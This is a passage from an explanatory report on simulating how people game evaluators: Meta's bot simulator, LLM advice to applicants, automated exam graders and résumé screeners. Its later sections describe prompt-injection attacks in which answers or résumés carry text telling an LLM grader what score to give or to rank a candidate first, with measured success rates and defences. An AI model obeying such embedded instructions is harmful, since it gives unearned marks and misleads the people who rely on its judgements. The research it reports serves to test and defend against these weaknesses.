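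Facebook already had more direct ways to measure abuse. Its *Spam fighting scale 2016* (2016) describes an event where the company's data scientists explained how they used user feedback and weighted sampling to estimate the amount of spam. These methods measure prevalence, but they need real users, so they don't work before launch.

#### Adaptation

A scammer bot that relearns after each new obstacle can reveal a way around it, which a fixed list of attacks couldn't do. But the number of rounds the bot needs has no known relation to how many weeks a criminal would need. Bots can make thousands of attempts, sometimes on a sped-up clock, while people share tips, give up or move to another platform.

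Ahlgren and colleagues list as an open problem the full arms race, in which the platform and the bots keep improving against each other. In 2020 the bots were still training on behaviour Facebook had seen before, according to Smith. Harman hoped reinforcement learning would eventually take them beyond that behaviour and let the company "get ahead of the bad behavior", as he put it in IPS News' *Facebook is creating a network filled with bad bots*.

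### What Meta published afterwards

Facebook described WW as "research-only" in July 2020. Harman said the bots had already done some strange things, but he wouldn't give details in case they helped scammers. The team's later papers show that WW became a working tool for testing software, and they contain much less about simulated criminals.

It is hard to check whether WW, Facebook's simulator, works properly, because nobody knows what a simulation ought to produce. Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing*, dealt with this by checking how results should change from one run to another. For example, a tighter privacy setting should never let a bot see more photos. They had more than 40 tests of this type, and running them offline reduced the share that gave inconsistent results from about 50% to zero. Passing these tests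 is evidence that the simulator runs correctly, but not that the bots behave like people.

*Measurement Challenges for Cyber Cyber Digital Twins* (Bojarczuk, Dvortsova and colleagues, 2021) treats validating WW's results as a research challenge. There appears to be no public comparison of WW's scammer bots with real scammers, either in the tricks they use or in how they respond to obstacles. Meta may have made one privately and would have good reasons not to publish it.

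#### Replaying real reports

In 2022 Meta used WW to test how it handles users' complaints about harmful posts. Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference*, describe a tool called ALPACAS, which turns records of real complaints into tests:

1. One bot posts a given type of content, such as a live video.
2. A second bot reports it, for example for unauthorised sales.
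3. A third bot plays the human reviewer and enters the decision from the original case, such as "delete".
4. The test passes if Facebook's systems then do what they did in the original case, which here means deleting the video.

ALPACAS produced 2,464 candidate tests from about 3 million records. Tuli and colleagues kept only those that passed more than 95% of the time over more than 50 runs, which left 39. Before ALPACAS, hand-written tests covered an average of 3.5% of the types of violation in the records. The full pool of candidates, not the final 39, raised this average to 24.1%.

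The tests found real bugs, including faults in logging and updates. Tuli and colleagues withhold the specifics for safety reasons, but these are ordinary software faults. The bots that found them were replaying old cases and didn't adapt or look for new ways around the rules.

ALPACAS also assumes that the human reviewer was right, so it tests whether Facebook carries out a decision, not whether the decision is correct. This leaves out a large part of an evaluator's job, and a test that copied the reviewers' decisions would count their mistakes as correct. In an experiment described by VentureBeat, Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported more than 300 posts that seemed to break Facebook's hate-speech rules, and Facebook removed only about half of them.

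#### Accounts with a history

The best published evidence for WW's usefulness comes from a search for crashes. Alshahwan and colleagues ran Sapienz, a Meta tool that explores the company's apps automatically by tapping and scrolling, with two kinds of test account. Some were empty, like those of new users. The others had posts, messages and friends from earlier interactions between bots in WW.

Across ten successive versions of each of five apps in the summer of 2023, Sapienz found 260 distinct crashes with the empty accounts and 560 with the fuller ones, an increase of 115%. The 560 included all 260 found with the empty accounts. An empty account gives Sapienz less to tap on, so the tool never reaches some parts of the app.

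Facebook for Android accounted for 266 of the 300 additional crashes. The increase for the other four apps combined was about 24%, but the fuller accounts found more crashes in all five. Bots don't have to be convincing as people to create useful test accounts, which supports Ahlgren and colleagues' claim about end-user realism, at least for crashes.

Meta also built a permanent simulated community, the Test Universe, where employees can take over a test user and try out features by hand. By August 2023 it had more than 80,000 test users, and about 21,000 employees had claimed one. It is unclear whether Meta still uses WW. Alshahwan and colleagues suggested that LLMs might be able to generate posts and interactions as realistic as those from a full simulation, without the expense of running one.

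## LLM advice to applicants and borrowers compared with the theory

An applicant who wants to get past an evaluator can ask an LLM for advice, and a modeller can ask on behalf of a simulated applicant. Xie and colleagues did this for five kinds of decision and compared the advice with the best response from strategic classification.

### Five decisions and 1,000 people in each

The decisions concern hiring, loans, law school, public assistance and personal income (whether someone earns more than $50,000). For each, Xie and colleagues trained a logistic classifier using a data set of between 27,000 and 250,000 real records. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.5 means a favourable decision. They then had 1,000 simulated people in each setting change their features to raise their scores.

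Effort counts as improvement when it goes into a causal feature, one that affects whether the person deserves the decision as well as the score. Effort on a non-causal feature changes only the score and counts as gaming. The numbers in brackets are conversion rates, like the 0.5 and 2 in the earlier résumé example.

| Setting | Causal features | Non-causal features |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Education (0.5), years of coding (0.5) | Previous salary (2), self-reported computer skills (2) |
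| Loans | Debt ratio (0.5), monthly income (0.5) | Share of available credit in use (2), open credit lines (2), real-estate loans (1) |
| Law school | Undergraduate grades (0.5), LSAT admission test (0.5) | None |
| Income | Education (0.5), weekly working hours (1) | None |
| Public assistance | Education (0.5), income (0.5) | Weekly working hours (2) |

If a person with features x makes efforts e, their features become x + We, where W contains the rates at which effort converts into changes in features. Xie and colleagues set these rates by judgement.

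The theoretical agent knows how much each feature affects the score and puts a fixed budget of effort where it raises the score most. The LLM doesn't see the scoring rule. Prompted to act as an adviser, it receives one person's profile and the list of features, and recommends a direction and an amount of effort for each feature. The simulated person then follows the recommendations exactly.

Xie and colleagues measured three outcomes. The score increase is the person's new score minus the old one. Qualification improvement is the same difference calculated with a second function, which represents what the person truly deserves and depends only on causal features. In one version of the test this function is the classifier itself, and in the other it is a neural network trained on the same data. Unfairness is the difference between the average gains of two social groups.

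### Results by setting

The first version of the study, from January 2025, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The table gives average changes in percentage points, with qualification measured by the classifier itself.

| Setting | Score: theory | Score: GPT-3.5 | Score: GPT-4o | Qualification: theory | Qualification: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 29.0 | 2.2 | 20.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Law school | 4.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
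| Income | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Loans | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Public assistance | 6.3 | −1.4 | 0.5 | 6.2 | −0.1 |

Hiring has by far the largest gains, and all of them come from gaming. The theoretical agent puts nearly all its effort into self-reported computer skills. GPT-4o also recommended a lot of effort on computer skills, and almost as much on education. GPT-3.5 recommended hardly any effort on computer skills, so its applicants gained about a ninth as much. An employer who ran this simulation would have forecast very different amounts of score inflation depending on which model played the applicants.

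In the law school setting, GPT-4o split effort almost evenly between grades and the LSAT, while the theoretical agent put twice as much into the LSAT. The even split still achieved 91% of the theoretical gain. With two features that both obviously help, it is hard to choose a split that does much worse than the best one.

The public assistance rule favours people who are worse off, so the theoretical agent mostly lowers its education level, which a real applicant could do only by hiding a qualification. Both LLMs recommended more education. Xie and colleagues suggest that training LLMs to match human preferences makes them less likely to recommend changes that make an applicant's circumstances worse.

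Unfairness was similar under the theory and the LLMs in four settings. In hiring, for example, the gap between age groups was 1.6 points for the theoretical response and 1.2 for GPT-4o. But in public assistance, the gap was 0.4 points for the theoretical response and 1.8 in the opposite direction for GPT-4o.

A revised version from September 2025 tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and concluded that on average LLM advice matches or exceeds the theoretical response. But the advice fell short in the loan setting, where the theoretical agents gained 9.5 points and those advised by the LLMs gained between 0.2 and 1.0. It also fell short on income.

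LLM advice can raise scores more than the best response does because the reported gains don't subtract the cost of effort. In the revision, effort e has a cost of e²/2 instead of coming out of a fixed budget. Suppose each unit of effort on a feature raises the score by 0.2. The best effort is then 0.2, which raises the score by 0.04 at a cost of 0.02. If an LLM recommends an effort of 0.5, the score rises by 0.10, but the cost is 0.125, so the applicant would have done better to make no effort. A higher average score therefore doesn't show that an LLM found a better strategy, because it may have recommended too much effort.

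### One loan applicant, two responses

This example compares the average efforts that the theory prescribes for a loan applicant with those that GPT-4o advised, both taken from the first version of the study. A minus sign means the applicant lowers the feature.

| Feature | Effort: theory | Points gained | Effort: GPT-4o | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −0.02 | 0.0 | −0.14 | 0.0 |
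| Monthly income | −0.22 | 0.5 | +0.31 | −0.7 |
| Share of credit in use | −0.35 | 1.4 | −0.20 | 0.8 |
| Open credit lines | 0.00 | 0.0 | −0.03 | 0.0 |
| Real-estate loans | +0.36 | 1.4 | +0.06 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 3.3 | | 0.3 |

Xie and colleagues report the efforts and the totals. The points for each feature can be approximated from these, because a best response on a fixed budget puts effort into each feature in proportion to the points a unit of effort adds there. Each entry in the GPT-4o column is the theoretical effort for that feature multiplied by GPT-4o's effort, scaled so that the theoretical column adds up to 3.3. The GPT-4o column adds up to 0.3, which matches the reported total, so the reconstruction seems sound.

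GPT-4o gives the advice most people would expect from a financial adviser, which is to earn more, owe less and use less of your credit. The theoretical agent instead takes out property loans and cuts its income. The classifier had evidently learned to give higher scores to people with lower incomes, probably because of a quirk in the data or the fitting. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LLMs did badly on loans because there were more features to consider. The breakdown points to a more specific cause, the advice to raise income, since GPT-4o's applicant would have gained about 1.0 point instead of 0.3 by leaving income unchanged.

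I would be a mistake to read this as a failure to imitate people.

Real borrowers don't try to earn less to get a loan, so the LLM is probably the better guide to their behaviour on this feature. The qualification measure has the same flaw as the score. It counts GPT-4o's applicants as 1.2 points less deserving after they raise their incomes and cut their debts.

### More varied and more even, but not shown to be human

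Because the classifier is essentially linear, the theoretical agents in a setting all make the same efforts, whatever their profiles. The LLMs gave different people different advice and usually spread effort over more features. Xie and colleagues consider this more human-like, but they collected no human responses for comparison, leaving that to future work.

The closest human evidence comes from *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024). The researchers asked 100 people to advise a family member how to divide 10 hours of preparation for a college application, and showed them a bar chart of the weight an AI system gave each part. Each part improved by 5 points an hour for the first four hours spent on it, 2.5 for the next four and 1 after that.

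When the parts had similar weights, 35 of 52 people found a best answer, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal. With two parts, the best plan was to spend 8 hours on the résumé and 2 on the cover letter, and people spent about two hours too few on the résumé. With four parts, they spent about four hours too few on the interview, which mattered most, and 18 of 24 spent time on a LinkedIn profile that wasn't worth any time.

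Ebrahimi and colleagues' participants spread their effort too evenly, as GPT-4o did in the hiring and law school settings. The causes may differ. The participants saw the weights and misjudged them, whereas GPT-4o never saw any weights, and an even split is a sensible hedge for someone who doesn't know what counts. An LLM that did see them might calculate the best plan and no longer behave like people.

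Variety in the simulated responses is also useful only if it resembles the variety among real people. In the Kenyan experiment, unexplained differences between people were essential for predicting which disclosed rules would do well. The LLMs' advice varied with each person's profile, but some of the variation presumably came from randomness in how LLMs generate text, since Xie and colleagues left the randomness setting at its default. Nobody has checked whether the spread matches that of real applicants.

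The study provides even less evidence about how common gaming would be. It assumes how much effort people need to make changes, whereas the Kenya study measured this, and every simulated person asks for advice and follows it completely. Each person also acts only once, so nobody can learn from a rejection and try something else.

The LLMs also could not discover a new exploit, because they could only raise or lower the listed features. This rules out tricks such as hiding text in a résumé. The division into causal and non-causal features also doesn't account for how an applicant changes a feature. Effort on computer skills always counts as gaming, even if the applicant takes a course, and effort on education always counts as improvement.

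### When real applicants ask an LLM too

Xie and colleagues give a good reply to doubts about whether simulated applicants behave like real ones. If real applicants ask LLMs what to do, the answers influence their behaviour, so a simulated response is partly a sample of real behaviour. The strength of this argument depends on how many applicants ask and how closely they follow the answers.

Many job applicants use AI, though surveys disagree about how many. In late 2024, 39% of 3,290 job candidates said they had used it during an application, according to Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025). About half of those users had it generate text for a résumé or cover letter. Fortune (2025) reported that three in four US job seekers used AI to polish applications. A software company's survey of 500 job seekers put AI use at 36%, according to the press release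 *36% of Job Seekers Use AI in Their Search* (2026).

For borrowers, PwC's *AI ambition meets consumer reality* (2026) found that 45% of more than 4,000 US consumers had used a generative AI tool for a financial question in the past year. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) reported the lower figure in its title from a Gallup poll. In the same poll, only about 3 in 10 adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise at managing money, according to *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (The Commercial Record, 2026).

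#### Following advice that takes effort

People often follow AI advice, but rarely exactly as given. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. That figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how much they changed.

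In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly measured how AI advice changed people's choices. They had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. The employees then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, chosen at random, and could revise their own. About 81% did, and nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, but on average only about halfway. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect.

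Advice can also have no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and the rest discussed it with no one. Neither kind of advice changed what they decided. But giving to charity is largely a matter of values, and an applicant who wants to know what a screener rewards has more reason to take advice.

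A modeller could build partial compliance into the simulation. With Choi and colleagues' results as a rough guide, a fifth of the simulated people would ignore the LLM, and the rest would move about halfway from their own plan to the recommended one. But the modeller would still need to know what people planned to do before they asked the LLM, which requires human data. People applying for a loan or a job may also move less than halfway, because the Korean employees only had to change some numbers on a screen, while a borrower has to earn the extra income.

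Assuming that everyone follows AI advice can produce an unrealistic simulated population. Stanford GSB describes a simulation in which people followed AI financial advice throughout their lives, and many retired with more than $1 million. About 40% of the real people who had written the prompts had less than $10,000 in savings. The comparison shows how far the advice can be from current behaviour, though it doesn't test what would happen if those people took it. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* adds that following the advice would bring people closer to standard economic models. Simulated people who always follow an LLM's advice may therefore share some of the faults of the textbook agents they replace.

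#### Sending what the LLM writes

The reply is much stronger when the LLM writes the submission itself, because following the advice then takes one click. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an AI cover-letter writer introduced in April 2023 on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term jobs. Of the workers with access, 64.6% tried it at least once, and it helped write 16.8% of all letters sent after the launch. Workers sent most of the AI letters with little or no editing. For these applicants, a simulation using the same tool would produce letters very close to the ones employers received.

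Even here, no one could have predicted from the tool itself how much workers would use it. Some used it for more than 90% of their applications, while nearly half used it for less than 10%. An operator would need usage records like these to decide how many simulated applicants should send AI letters.

Using the tool made letters about 1.3 standard deviations more closely tailored to the job advert, but employers adjusted. After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply weakened by 52%, starting in the first month. The link also weakened for letters written without the tool, although some of those may have come from GPT-4, released a month before the tool. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake. Cui and colleagues found only weak evidence that access to the tool got workers more replies. In a one-round simulation with a fixed rule,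 like Xie and colleagues', applicants would have received the whole benefit of better tailoring.

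## Automated graders: scripted gaming answers and what real students did

Employers on Freelancer.com could stop trusting tailored cover letters once AI made them common, but an automated exam grader keeps applying the standard it was trained on until someone retrains it. Its operator therefore has good reason to look for weaknesses before deploying it.

Test publishers have used scripts to check whether automated graders can be gamed for more than a decade. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, used simulation to measure how easily students could game automated scoring. Educational Testing Service, a US test publisher, lists a method called *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming*. It scores a set of real answers, alters them all in the same way, scores them again and compares the results. A script like this is the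 simplest kind of simulated student, since it has one strategy and can't learn.

### Three scripts for a medical exam

The National Board of Medical Examiners, a US organisation that produces exams for medical schools, has a grader called ACTA (Analysis of Clinical Text for Assessment) that marks short answers as correct or incorrect. One question describes a 26-year-old man with tingling fingers, weak legs and no reflexes, two weeks after a respiratory infection, and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The correct answer is "Guillain-Barré syndrome".

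ACTA doesn't work out the diagnosis. It compares the answer with earlier ones:

1. A language model converts the answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. ACTA finds the most similar answer among those that people have already marked.
3. If the two are similar enough, the new answer gets the same mark as the old one.

ACTA grades genuine answers very well. Its F1 score, which falls when a grader accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, is about 0.98 out of 1. But suppose a student writes "Guillain-Barré syndrome or myasthenia gravis". On an invented similarity scale from 0 to 1, this answer might score 0.90 against a stored "Guillain-Barré syndrome", marked correct, and 0.85 against a stored "myasthenia gravis", marked incorrect. ACTA would accept the answer, although the student hasn't chosen a diagnosis.

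Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, tested ACTA on 71 questions from an end-of-semester exam, with 36,735 answers from 24,235 medical students. They then used scripts to generate answers that a student who didn't know the diagnosis might try:

- Words from the question: a random selection of words from the description of the patient, sometimes consecutive and sometimes limited to medical terms.
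- Case summary: a summary of the patient's case by ChatGPT.
- Mixed answer: the correct diagnosis together with plausible wrong ones, which the exam's rules count as incorrect.

The final sets contained 14,657, 573 and 584 answers respectively. Almost none deserved credit, so the share a grader accepted is its false positive rate. The table also includes two later tests of ACTA and a test of GPT-4.

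| Scripted answer | ACTA, no gaming answers in training | ACTA, trained on all three scripts | ACTA, trained on the other two scripts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Case summary | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Mixed answer | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

Mixed answers were by far the best way to fool the original ACTA. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues summarise an earlier study, led by Peter Baldwin of the same Board, that found much the same. In that study, five ways of reusing the question text succeeded 6% to 16% of the time, and listing several answers with one correct succeeded 57% of the time.

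A real student using this trick would succeed less than 43.5% of the time, because the script always includes the right diagnosis and a student who is guessing may leave it out. If the student's list contained it half the time, and ACTA rejected every list without it, the trick would work about 22% of the time. The rates also don't measure how many students would try it.

### Training on known tricks

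A common remedy is to add gaming answers to the training data with the mark they deserve. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) also suggests doing this for LLM graders and then testing them again. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues trained ACTA on 70% of the scripted answers, marked incorrect, and tested it on the other 30%. The false positive rate for mixed answers fell by about nine-tenths, to 4.1%, and the F1 score on genuine answers remained high. ACTA could now match a new answer containing two diagnoses to similar answers marked incorrect.

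That test was easy in one respect, because the same scripts had produced both the training and the test answers. Real students might invent other strategies. To simulate this, the researchers trained ACTA on two strategies and tested it on the third. This training reduced the share of case summaries ACTA accepted from 18.9% to 4.0%, and the share of mixed answers from 43.5% to 6.7%. It didn't help with words from the question. ACTA accepted 6.7% of those, slightly more than the 6.1% it had accepted with no gaming answers in its training.

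Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues conclude that the best training examples are the ones that fool the grader most often, such as mixed answers. But when they left out words from the question, only 1,157 gaming answers remained for training, about 16 per question, compared with more than 15,000 when they left out either of the other strategies. The weak result may therefore come from too few examples rather than the wrong kind. Combining ACTA with four language models trained on medical or scientific text did reduce the rate for words from the question to 4.0%, even without examples of that strategy.

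Leaving out a strategy is still only a mild test of how well a grader handles unexpected answers. The same team chose all three scripts, and all three rearrange or summarise medical text, whereas a student might do something quite different.

### Other graders have other weaknesses

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also had GPT-4 mark 100 answers of each type, given only the question and the answer. The ranking was the reverse of ACTA's. GPT-4 accepted one of the mixed answers, which had fooled ACTA most often, and 11 of those using words from the question. It also accepted about 6% of genuine incorrect answers, so only the rate for words from the question is noticeably higher than its usual error rate, and with such small samples even that difference is uncertain.

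GPT-4 also made different kinds of errors from ACTA. It sometimes filled in what the student had left out. For example, it could give credit for a diagnosis the answer never named if the summary listed the right symptoms. An operator who replaced ACTA with GPT-4 would need to rerun all the scripts, because ACTA's results would be a poor guide to GPT-4's weaknesses.

A newer grader resisted most of the old tricks. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that their company, Acuity Insights, had built to score personal and professional skills from 1 to 5. LLMs look for evidence of a skill such as collaboration, and a simple statistical model turns this evidence into a score. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers by script:

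- Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. In an earlier system by other researchers, the same trick had raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale.
- Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer and had almost no effect on the score.
- Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average to 3.28.

The gain from the stock sentence is small, but the script added only one, and students can memorise several. Walsh and Ivan report often seeing such phrases in real answers.

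### A grader that students could run themselves

In spring 2024, National Taiwan University used GPT-4 to mark six of the ten assignments in a course with 1,028 students. Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator*, describe how it worked:

1. The student pasted her work into a web page, which combined it with the marking instructions and sent both to GPT-4. Students could read the instructions.
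2. GPT-4 replied with a written assessment and a score.
3. The student could revise the work and try again, or run it again unchanged. A free daily allowance covered about 80 runs per two-week assignment.
4. She submitted whichever assessment she liked best, and its score became her mark.

In a survey at the end of the course, 47% of the 838 students who let the researchers use their responses said they had tried to manipulate the grader on at least one assignment. Those students made up about 82% of the class. The survey was part of an assignment, but students earned the credit whatever they answered.

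There is some support for the students' self-reports, although self-reports about cheating are often unreliable. Manipulation was most common on the second homework, an essay, where 44% of students admitted to it. When Chiang and colleagues later had GPT-4 check the submissions, it also flagged about 44% of students. The matching totals suggest that few students hid what they had done, though the students flagged may not have been the same people who admitted to it.

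The students added text to their work that told the grader what score to give, changed the marking criteria, or gave it an easier task. Chiang and colleagues ran five of these submissions through the grader 20 times each. Two worked every time, and one of them got 94 when the maximum score was 10. Another averaged 3.6 out of 10, with scores ranging from 0 to 10, so it probably failed about two times in three. At that rate, a student who needed only one success would have had a 98% chance of getting it within ten runs.

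Staff tried to strengthen the marking instructions in later assignments, but students reported that the grader was still easy to manipulate in the last assignment. GPT-4 was much better at spotting manipulation after marking than at resisting it during marking. Staff didn't change any marks based on this later check because they had never told students about it.

#### Why so many tried

The course was an introduction to generative AI, and staff chose not to ban manipulation because they considered the weaknesses of LLM graders part of the subject. Some students may have seen it as an experiment rather than as cheating. About 80% of the class studied electrical engineering or computer science, and 51% of these students tried to manipulate the grader, compared with 27% of liberal arts students. The overall rate of 47% is therefore a poor estimate for other kinds of courses, such as a history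 course that forbids manipulation.

The grading procedure also increased the incentive to game the grader. A failed attempt had no consequences because the student could discard it, and no staff member ran the final assessment. The students had read the marking instructions, so they knew what they needed to override.

Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, used LLMs to mark written answers in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana, Slovenia, and observed no attempts at manipulation all semester. The 119 students were mainly master's students in computer science. More than 92% of survey respondents had used LLM tools for the assignments, so most were familiar with the technology.

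But the Ljubljana students never saw the marking instructions, and the LLM marked each answer only once, after the deadline. Human assistants marked a random quarter of the answers, and students didn't know which ones. A student who put an instruction to the grader in five answers would have had a 76% chance of a person marking at least one of them. Staff may have missed some attempts in the answers they didn't mark by hand, and the two courses differed in too many ways to identify a single cause. Poličar and colleagues suspect that the prospect of human review deterred students from trying.

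Students don't always resubmit work when an AI grader lets them. According to *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), an average of 8.7% of students in 33 school classrooms with AI grading submitted work more than once, though the figure was 66.7% in one classroom.

Hiding the grader would remove some of the incentive to game it, but in Taiwan, more than half of the engineering and computing students and about 47% of the liberal arts students said that having no access to the grader or its instructions would be unacceptable. Around three-quarters would have accepted free practice runs followed by a final assessment run by staff. Under that arrangement, students could still submit manipulated work, but they couldn't choose the luckiest result.

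### What the scripts would have missed

The scripted answers for the medical exam contain only medical text. That made sense for ACTA, which just compares answers and has no instructions to override. GPT-4 does follow instructions, so students can write answers that try to override them, as nearly half of the Taiwanese students did. GPT-4's false positive rates of 1% to 11% don't cover that strategy.

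The scripts also submit each answer only once. About 150 students in Taiwan complained that the same work got different scores on different runs, and one compared the process to a slot machine. Running the grader again doesn't quite fit the definition of gaming, because the essay hasn't changed, but the student still ends up with a score she doesn't deserve. A grader that looks secure against a single attempt can be vulnerable to repeated ones. If a medical student could submit ten different mixed answers and keep the best mark, and each had an independent 4.1% chance of success, she would succeed 34% of the time. Her answers would probably resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 4.1%.

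A script could measure part of this risk by submitting the same work several times. Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) did this in *Beyond Unit Tests* with the homework of 23 machine-learning students in Qatar. Over five runs, gpt-4.1 gave 65% of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than 1 point. With gpt-5, only 13% got the same total every time, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The researchers attribute this mainly to a setting that controls randomness, which they could set to zero for gpt-4.1 but not for gpt-5. The more capable model would therefore be easier to exploit for students who can choose among several runs.

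The reasons a student starts gaming are harder to script. Some of the Taiwanese students revised their work as the grader advised but got similar comments and no higher score. Others said it seemed impossible to get full marks without manipulating the grader. These complaints fit Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, in which students cheat when honest effort earns less than cheating. A script that always games can't show that a badly calibrated grader drives honest students to start gaming.

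One student got the grader to write an essay and then mark its own work, a trick that Chiang and colleagues had not seen in the research literature. A list of scripts drawn from that literature would not have included it. Students also reported that the grader preferred longer answers, a weakness that a simple padding script might well have caught.

### Test takers who keep up with the grader

The Taiwan survey was conducted once, at the end of the course. Pearson, which runs an English test used for university admission and immigration, has tracked attempts to game it over several months. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes test takers who memorise an essay with gaps and fill in a few words to suit the question. Forums, influencers and test-preparation companies supply these templates online.

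Pearson built a detector that measures how much of an essay overlaps with known templates or with the question. In a test on 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that people had labelled as heavily templated and flagged none of the other 51. The company would rather miss some templates than penalise honest writers.

After Pearson released the detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Staff read recent essays and found that many test takers had switched to new templates. Online advisers were telling them that the algorithm had changed. Pearson updated its list, and detection jumped, then declined again as advisers updated their advice. The same rise and fall followed each release. Samant and colleagues withhold the percentages and dates, so outsiders can't tell how quickly test takers adapted or how many did.

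The held-out test of ACTA covers one step of this process, when a strategy appears that the grader hasn't seen. It can't show how soon the next one will appear, or that test takers will learn about it from a video. It also leaves out that some online advisers now tell people a template alone won't get a high score and that they need to address the question and write correct English. If test takers follow this advice, the detector will have led some of them to write better answers instead of gaming the grader.

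### Attackers and students played by LLMs

Since the Taiwan course, researchers have also begun to script instructions addressed to the grader. In a study of Estonian school-leaving essays, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), one inserted instruction raised an unprotected grader's scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Hajizada and colleagues tried six types of attack on a protected grader, using three questions. None raised the average score on any question when the grader was gpt-4.1. With the cheaper gpt-4.1-mini, all six raised scores on one question, by an average of 1 point out of 10.

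Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Important: You should give me full credits!*, with five LLM graders, 30 questions and 100 real student answers to each question. Across all graders and attacks, 56.9% of attempts succeeded, meaning they raised the score. A warning in the grader's instructions helped somewhat, and a separate filter that screened answers for attacks usually helped more.

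One of their attackers is the closest thing so far to an LLM student that adapts to a grader. An LLM writes a piece of text, and the software adds it to a batch of practice answers and submits them for grading. The LLM then uses the change in scores to write another version. The software keeps the best version after each round and tests the final one on new questions.

This attacker generally did worse than fixed templates written by people. Li and colleagues suggest that the LLM had little to learn from because it couldn't tell from a score alone why an attempt failed. The Taiwanese students had much more information, since they could read the marking instructions and GPT-4's full assessment. An LLM with the same information might do better. Even then, it would only be searching for exploits, without having to study for a course or worry that a teacher might read its answer.

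Other researchers have used LLMs to simulate students in more detail, but mainly to study learning. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents with specific knowledge gaps, misconceptions and personality traits, which developers use to test tutoring software and train teachers. In *AgentSchool* (2026), the simulated students also form cliques, and some become opinion leaders. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such simulations are valid only if the modeller specifies what each student knows and how they learn. To simulate gaming, the modeller would also have to specify what students know about the grader and what they are willing to do.

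Simulated students have cheated in at least one study. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) first put a professor and three students, all played by LLMs, in a single room, and nobody cheated. The researchers expected cheating, so they added places where students could talk without the professor overhearing. The students then asked to copy one another's work. This suggests that simulated students need realistic opportunities to cheat as well as motives. But the researchers changed the simulation until it produced the behaviour they expected, so the result can't count as a prediction.

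No published study appears to have LLM students face a grader repeatedly, choose between studying and gaming it, and share what they learn, with a real class for comparison. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) notes that student gaming is well documented but that research on language systems rarely measures it. The courses in Taiwan and Ljubljana would be a demanding benchmark for such a simulation. Given two classes of computer scientists and the rules of each course, it would have to produce gaming attempts by about half the students in one class and almost none in the other.

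## Résumé screeners: simulated manipulation and 197,000 real résumés

Researchers have simulated job applicants gaming an LLM evaluator and have also counted how many real applicants try it. Neither has been done for students. The simulation and the count came from different teams and weren't designed to match, but they still show how much a simulated attack can differ from what applicants actually do.

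### One extra sentence in a pool of ten

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rank pools of ten invented résumés for an IT support job that required at least five years' experience. The résumés shared a template and differed in quality only by years of experience. Weak candidates had five years and strong candidates had ten. Some pools contained ten weak candidates, and others contained five weak and five strong.

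Some candidates then added a sentence with no new qualifications. In one version it praised the candidate, and in the other it told the model to rank the candidate first. The researchers varied how many candidates added the sentence and whether they were strong or weak, and compared each ranking with one made without it.

Each entry in the table gives the average number of places gained when a single candidate added it, followed by the share of rounds in which that candidate moved up.

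| Candidate | Added text | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Most places possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | Praise | 4.2 (86%) | 0.6 (7%) | 4.5 |
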